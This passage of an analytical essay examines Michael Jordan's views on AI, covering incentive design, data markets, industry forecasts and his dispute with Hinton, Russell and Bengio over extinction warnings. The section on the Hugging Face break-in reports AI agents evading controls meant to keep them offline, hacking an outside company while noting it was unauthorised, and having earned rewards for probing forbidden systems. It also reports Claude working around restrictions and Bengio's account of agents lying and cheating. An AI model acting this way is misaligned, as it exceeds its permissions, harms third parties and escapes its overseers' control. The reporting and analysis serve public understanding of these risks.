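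He draws most on mechanism design, which starts from a desired outcome and works out rules under which self-interested people produce it. One of his examples is drug approval, where a company knows more about its drug than the regulator does. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If approval is worth $1 billion, a useless drug brings in $50 million on average, so the company profits by submitting as many as it can. The regulator's test is as strict as before, but more of the drugs submitted are useless, so a larger share of the approved drugs is useless too.

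Suppose instead that approval pays only $200 million. A useless drug now earns $10 million on average, which only covers the trial, so submitting it makes no profit. A drug that passes 80% of the time still earns $160 million on average. The regulator therefore benefits from what the company knows about its drug, without the company having to reveal it.

Statisticians describe this with an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the drug does not work. Here the e-value is 20 if the drug passes and 0 if it fails. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time, so its e-value averages 1. The company's payoff is its $10 million stake multiplied by the e-value. Jordan and his co-authors proved that contracts of this kind give the right incentives if and only if they are based on e-values. But the American drug regulator does not control what an approved drug earns, so it would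 need new powers to use these contracts.

### A market for data

The data market is his most detailed example. A person uses a platform, such as a payment service, that improves by learning from their purchases. Fees do not cover the platform's costs, so it also sells data to a third party, perhaps for market research. The user loses privacy and gets nothing extra in return.

Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, let platforms protect users by adding random noise to the data before selling them. More noise means more privacy but a lower price. The platforms first decide whether to operate and how much noise to add. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer accepts or declines. Each player's gain is:

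user = ½ × (number of platforms joined) − α × I

platform = ½ + price − cost

buyer = β × I − prices paid

I is how much the buyer learns about the user, α is how much the user minds this, and β is how much the buyer values the information. The ½ is the benefit from the service, which the platform shares because a good service also brings it revenue.

In an example with α = 4 and β = 1, a single platform has data that describe exactly what the buyer wants to know. Without noise, I is ½ and the user's gain is ½ − 2 = −1½, so the user stays away. The platform adds noise until I falls to ⅛, where the user's gain is zero, just enough to join. It stops there because more noise would lower its price. The buyer pays ⅛, the full value of the information.

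When a second, similar platform enters, the user gets twice the service but the buyer learns twice as much, so the user's gain is again 1 − 4 × ¼ = 0. The platforms' data overlap, so each can charge only for what it adds, about 0.107. The buyer pays 0.214 for information worth 0.25 and keeps the difference, so competition helps the buyer but not the user.

In interviews Jordan gives a more optimistic account, in which users move to the platform with better privacy, which then gets more data and improves its service. In this model, however, each platform adds slightly less noise once it has a competitor. Jordan wants designers to put first what economists call social welfare, the sum of everyone's gains. A second platform raises that sum if the buyer values the data enough, but the sum can rise while the user gains nothing.

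Rules can change this, and a complete ban on selling data is not always the best one. Suppose a large platform has a cost of 0.3 per user and a small one 0.51. The small one cannot survive on the ½ from its service alone. The model's formulas then give:

| Rule | Platforms operating | What the buyer learns (I) | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Both | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither may sell data | Large only | 0 | 0.50 |
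| Both must add the same heavy noise | Both | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Large may not sell, small must add heavy noise | Both | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The ban drives out the small platform, so the user loses its service. Heavy noise keeps that platform in business while the user gives up little privacy. If both platforms were cheap to run, a ban would be best for the user, since neither would leave.

To choose the noise level, though, a regulator has to know the platforms' costs and how much users and buyers value the data. Much of this is private information, which Jordan says a central body lacks. If the noise level is even slightly too high, the small platform closes. The model also has only one typical user and one buyer, and its main results assume that the user cares a lot about privacy. Jordan calls it a toy. It is still more precise than most discussions of data rights, and it shows that more competition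 does not necessarily protect users.

This programme does not rule out AGI, since platforms and buyers could run far more capable models under the same rules. Jordan argues that researchers should spend more of their effort on those rules.

He offers United Masters, a music company, as a working example. Its software matches songs to brands that need music, and a musician gets paid when a brand uses a song. Other brands can see how audiences react and approach the musician themselves. Jordan discloses in the paper that he sits on the company's board and advised on the design of this market. He writes that the company has signed over 1.5 million musicians and created jobs, but that figure does not measure how many musicians earn a living from it. His research chair at Inria also has corporate sponsors, including the energy company EDF and the telecoms company Orange.

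He also wants AI companies to pay the people whose work they use, and said in May 2026 that Anthropic was finally doing so. In November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), authors began to receive roughly $2,200 per work from the company's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright lawsuit. The kind of market Jordan wants would instead set a continuing price based on what each contribution is worth.

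### His business forecasts

Jordan has also predicted that the companies' current business will not last. In February 2025 he said the race to build the biggest LLM was "not feasible" and would "ruin us". Two weeks earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value in a day, partly because of the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek.

If he meant that companies could not keep the race going, he has been wrong for almost two years. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts the chipmaker's latest quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. If he meant that the race would end in financial ruin, the question is open. In late November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*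 (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. This supports his worry but doesn't prove him right, and he gave no date.

His forecast about assistants is easier to test. In May 2026 he said that few people would want a secretary whispering on their shoulder all day and that they would "turn the damn thing off". On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI did not open its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month until 2 December, Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

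These figures are evidence against the idea that few people would want an assistant. They don't show how many will keep using one, since people may try it and later switch it off. The share of Muse users still active after a year would be a fair test of that. By October Jordan had softened the claim, telling Cerf that for many people an assistant would be as much an annoyance as a help, and that it could not alone justify the industry's spending.

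In the same interview, Jordan said that companies would rather run AI themselves than pay OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models make this possible because their developers publish the trained numbers, so anyone can run the models. He was "almost certain" that firms would see this as a viable path. He said the market would then shift that way and the two companies "could collapse", though the economy would not necessarily collapse with them. He thought Anthropic had found more of a market than OpenAI because it focused on code, but doubted it would lead forever.

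Investors in Anthropic have so far bet against Jordan's forecast. The company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the largest public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares dipped below their offer price of $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI's reported slowdown fits Jordan's forecast better, but slower growth is far from collapse and need not come from customers switching to open models.

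The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. They may be good enough for many firms, but others may need the best models and pay for them. Two months is too short to tell, and "could collapse" is too vague to test without a date. He could make a testable prediction by saying, for example, that open-weight models will handle half of companies' AI work by the end of 2028.

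## Why does Jordan call extinction warnings harmful, and what do those he criticises reply?

Jordan's public case against extinction warnings began in July 2023, when he called the idea of smart machines killing all humans science fiction, according to CGTN's summary of its interview with him. By 2026 he was arguing that the warnings themselves do harm, a different claim that needs different evidence.

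Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk in May 2026 that he is bothered most by the warnings' effect on people in their early twenties. He said they want to build things that help their families, but famous researchers tell them either that the work may wipe out humanity or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. He called this "so demoralizing". He also thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from jobs, concentrated power and harm to teenagers. He said he worries "more about labor and capital relationships" than about AI "deciding to take over".

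In October he added that companies use the warnings to escape accountability. He told Cerf that a listed company has to explain itself to shareholders every three months, and that saving humanity is a "ready-made excuse" for missing a target. Anthropic has been listed only since November, so there is little evidence yet to test this claim.

Jordan accepts some discussion of extinction. He told Cerf that society sometimes needs to talk about far-fetched things, but that such talk does harm when it dominates. Schrepel reports that in late November Jordan was still frustrated by a debate split between people who want to build ever bigger systems and people who fear the machines will kill us all.

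Jordan gives much weaker reasons for thinking the disaster won't happen than for disliking the warnings. In May he said he would hate robots to take over but didn't expect it, because there is too much good in human nature. The good in human nature is a reason to prevent a takeover, but it doesn't make one less likely. He also said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, sounded like a metaphor, and that he did not see it getting out of control "like a virus".

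### Hinton's argument and Jordan's version of it

Jordan's main target is Geoffrey Hinton, his co-author on the 1991 mixtures-of-experts paper and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. As Jordan told Cerf, Hinton's argument runs like this:

1. We have figured out how the brain works.
2. We can therefore reproduce it in silicon.
3. We can then copy it as many times as we want.
4. The copies combine what they learn, which produces a kind of exponential growth and then superintelligence.

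Jordan's verdict was that "none of the steps in this argument is credible".

Hinton argues from nearly the opposite premise. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the BBC that the intelligence developers were building was very different from ours. A few months earlier, he had written in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* that backpropagation remained implausible as an account of how the cortex learns. He worries that digital networks may have a better way of learning than brains do.

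Hinton bases this on how brains and digital networks share knowledge. A brain's connection strengths suit only its own neurons, so a person can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking or writing. He estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. Two copies of a digital network have identical connection strengths, or weights, so they can share what they have learned about every weight, which may mean exchanging billions or trillions of numbers. He compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

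This part is ordinary engineering. Developers give k copies of a model different data, and each copy i works out how its weights w should change to reduce its errors. If g_i is the gradient that copy i calculates, and η sets the size of the step, then every copy makes the same update:

w_new = w − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_k) / k.

Every day, companies copy models and pool what the copies learn, so each copy gains something from data that only the others saw. Jordan is therefore wrong to reject every step.

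He has a better case against exponential growth. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 removes only about 29% of the remaining error. Pooling lets a model learn from more data than any person could read in a lifetime, but it doesn't by itself make progress accelerate. Acceleration would require AI systems to get better at improving AI, which is a separate claim with its own evidence.

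Jordan's version also leaves out the argument for why this would be dangerous. At a conference at MIT in May 2023, Hinton argued that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, he said of digital beings more intelligent than people that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control". Jordan's remarks about the brain do not address Hinton's argument about control, which a critic could challenge by arguing that developers will choose which goals such systems can pursue, or that people will notice and stop them.

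Jordan's version therefore represents the copying and pooling fairly, but not the premise. Hinton did spend much of his career trying to understand the brain, and he thinks LLMs understand language much as people do, which may be where Jordan's version comes from.

### Russell and Bengio

Stuart Russell's argument doesn't depend on any claim about the brain. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he calls machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage in pursuing it. The machine needn't be conscious to do this, just as a chess program needn't be conscious to beat a human player.

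Russell adds that nobody can tell what an LLM's objective is. People write to persuade, to sell or to win someone over, and a model that learns to imitate their words may pick up those aims too. Jordan says that we do not understand the brain, but even if he is right, that does not weaken Russell's case, which rests on our not understanding the machine.

Jordan and Russell, who are colleagues at Berkeley, agree on more than Jordan's tone suggests. In the same testimony, Russell described research from his own group in which an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual style. He concluded that superhuman performance may sometimes be an illusion. The remedy he proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* is a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and therefore keeps checking with them. This is close to what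 Jordan asks for when he objects to a "God figure" who writes down everyone's values in advance.

Russell's demands are also milder than the phrase "extinction warning" implies. In October 2025 he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement against the race to superintelligence. Russell said it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

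Jordan partly exempts Bengio, his former postdoc, from his criticism. He told Cerf that Bengio was "a little different" because he takes action and works directly on safety. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that will not scheme against people. Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million to its work.

Bengio's position in 2026 is no milder than Hinton's, though. In February, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several concerns, including early signs of deception, had been "only theoretical until this year". On 23 September he briefed the UN Security Council and named misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as global threats (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance for the most advanced AI, and for developers to report every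 security incident.

Bengio has also answered the charge of science fiction, more carefully than anyone else on Jordan's list. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, he explains the year's incidents as a result of how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate text by people who had goals of their own. Trial and error then strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, including undetected cheating. Staying in operation and gaining control help with many goals, so a system may behave as if it wanted them although nobody asked for this. Bengio compares saying that such a system "tries" something to saying that a plant seeks sunlight, and makes no claim about consciousness. He calls these explanations hypotheses. If they are right, such behaviour could become more serious as models improve, unless developers train them differently.

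### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Its agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff did not direct or oversee this, and did not know about it for several days, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

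Jordan told Cerf that these were above all "bad engineering practices". He said OpenAI had run rather stupid experiments, letting the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraging it. He said "doomers" then turned the result into a story about self-aware agents that wanted to destroy humanity.

Much of the evidence supports the first part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests with reduced safeguards and agents that almost never gave up. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. In *OpenAI was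 warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) relays a *New York Times* story that two employees had told executives about poor monitoring months earlier. According to the story, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time.

The word "encouraging" is only partly right. OpenAI did not want these agents to attack another company, and it had not given many of them internet access or any way to talk to each other. But it found that during training they had earned rewards for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone. Jordan warns about this kind of mistake in his own work on incentives. An agent that earns the same reward for cheating as for honest work has an incentive to cheat, like the drug companies in his approval example.

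His interest in collectives is also more relevant to the incident than he has acknowledged. The agents divided up the work, offered one another help and picked up where others had left off. OpenAI says this took them well beyond what any single agent might have achieved, although they also got in each other's way. No lone superintelligence was involved, but Jordan thinks intelligence lies partly in groups, which gives him a reason to take a group like this seriously.

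OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but they continued anyway. A stronger barrier would have stopped them, but it would not explain why they continued after noticing this.

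Anthropic reported milder cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Similar behaviour at two companies is harder to blame on one careless team, though the whole industry could share the same bad habits.

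The "bad engineering" explanation is compatible with the warnings. Jordan told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad things could get. But in his 2018 essay, he pointed out that people put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and that some collapsed with tragic consequences. Hinton, Russell and Bengio say that AI is at this stage too. They disagree with Jordan about how large the worst accident could be, and whether anyone would be left to learn from it. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, so it cannot settle that disagreement.

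### Is the call for a slowdown "theater"?

After the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. Jordan dismissed this as "theater". He thinks the companies know they will carry on, want to look like the good guys and would like total control over how governments regulate them.

OpenAI did make some sacrifices by locking away the model chiefly responsible and delaying its most advanced training runs. But when it announced these steps on 26 August, it was already strengthening safeguards for its next model, Astra, so the delay was hardly a change of course.

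Bengio shares much of Jordan's suspicion. In an open letter to AI researchers, published by the newsletter Transformer on 8 October, Bengio (2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given UN speeches very similar to his own. He wrote that they were not acting like leaders who truly believe they have a choice. He also rejects the excuse that China will get there first, which Jordan mocks. Bengio told people who put safety first to leave these companies.

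If the companies are only performing, their voluntary promises are worth little and the case for outside regulation is stronger. Nine days after Jordan's interview appeared, BetaKit reported that Hinton, Bengio and 400 scientists were calling for an international regulator and for companies to disclose AI security breaches publicly (Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). These measures would take away the control that Jordan says the companies want.

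### Coxon's resignation and the question of motives

Jacob Coxon, a young researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He told *TIME* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible, even if they saw "a decent chance" of everything spiralling out of control.

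Jordan told Cerf that many of the people who resign like this are naive 25-year-olds who are not really engineers. He said they know a resignation will get them attention and let them feel virtuous, and that they claim to give up money while keeping their stock options. He offered no evidence about Coxon's finances or state of mind. He also said that Hinton had never created a company that offers real services to real people.

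Others who gave similar warnings do not fit this description well. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, agreed with Coxon that the companies were on track to impose an unprecedented risk on society. He had left about two weeks earlier to join METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and wrote about his reasons only after Coxon resigned. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly very soon. He announced that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

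Even if Jordan were right about every one of these people, the risk would be the same size, and a vain person's warning could still be correct. Motives matter when the public has to take someone's word for what happens inside a company, since a witness who gains from a story deserves more doubt. They matter much less when others can check the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, for example, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

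People who dismiss the warnings can have motives too. Bengio admits that for years he played down the danger because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. Any researcher who helped to build machine learning has the same reason to dismiss the warnings, though this proves nothing about Jordan either.

### Do the warnings distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then said how worried they were about different harms.

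The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. So worrying more about one danger does not seem to make people worry less about another. Overall, participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of Jordan's claim, but weaker evidence about newspapers, parliaments and research funders, which have limited space, time and money. The experiments also measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, and months of coverage like that of autumn 2026 could have a different effect. But the campaigners warn about more than extinction. The 2025 statement on superintelligence also listed economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties, and Bengio raised concentrated power at the Security Council.

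Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument that extinction warnings can lead to harmful policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. They argue that if this forecast is right, drastic measures against superintelligence will make things much worse, for example by increasing inequality. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and help society withstand shocks. Unlike Jordan's argument about morale, theirs explicitly depends on which forecast is correct.

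### "Whether it's even true or not"

There appears to be no published survey or experiment on whether extinction warnings discourage students from going into engineering. Jordan is describing an impression, though it carries some weight because he has taught many students. DeepLearning.AI's complaint that AGI hype puts high-school students off certain subjects is more about promises than warnings. Falling enrolment would not show that warnings were the cause, since students also hear that AI will take programming jobs. Researchers could test the effect fairly by showing some students an extinction warning, others an article about job losses and others something neutral, and then following what they chose to study.

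The warnings may also attract people to safety work. Benton and Christiano both took safety jobs in response to the danger, and Bengio is trying to recruit more people. Jordan had other work in mind, but their response does not look like despair.

He went furthest in May 2026, when he described the idea that one could fuse many artificial brains into something with incalculable powers and said "whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it". This was a spoken remark, and his later comments to Cerf were more moderate. Taken literally, though, the remark needs an argument that harm to morale can outweigh the value of the warnings whether or not they are true.

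No such argument works, because nobody can tell whether the warnings are worth the harm they do without considering how likely extinction is. Suppose the warnings put 10,000 talented people off engineering, which would be a serious loss. They are probably not worth it if the chance of extinction is one in a billion, but they almost certainly are if the chance is one in a hundred and the warnings help to reduce it.

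The one exception would be a disaster that nobody could do anything about, where thinking about it would only add misery. Jordan can't rely on that exception, because he believes better engineering prevents accidents. Harm to morale can support a narrower conclusion, that people who give warnings should say how uncertain the danger is and what can be done about it, and shouldn't tell 20-year-olds that nothing is left for them.

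Jordan handled an alarming claim better in the ultrasound example from his 2018 essay, where he asked whether the statistics behind it still applied.
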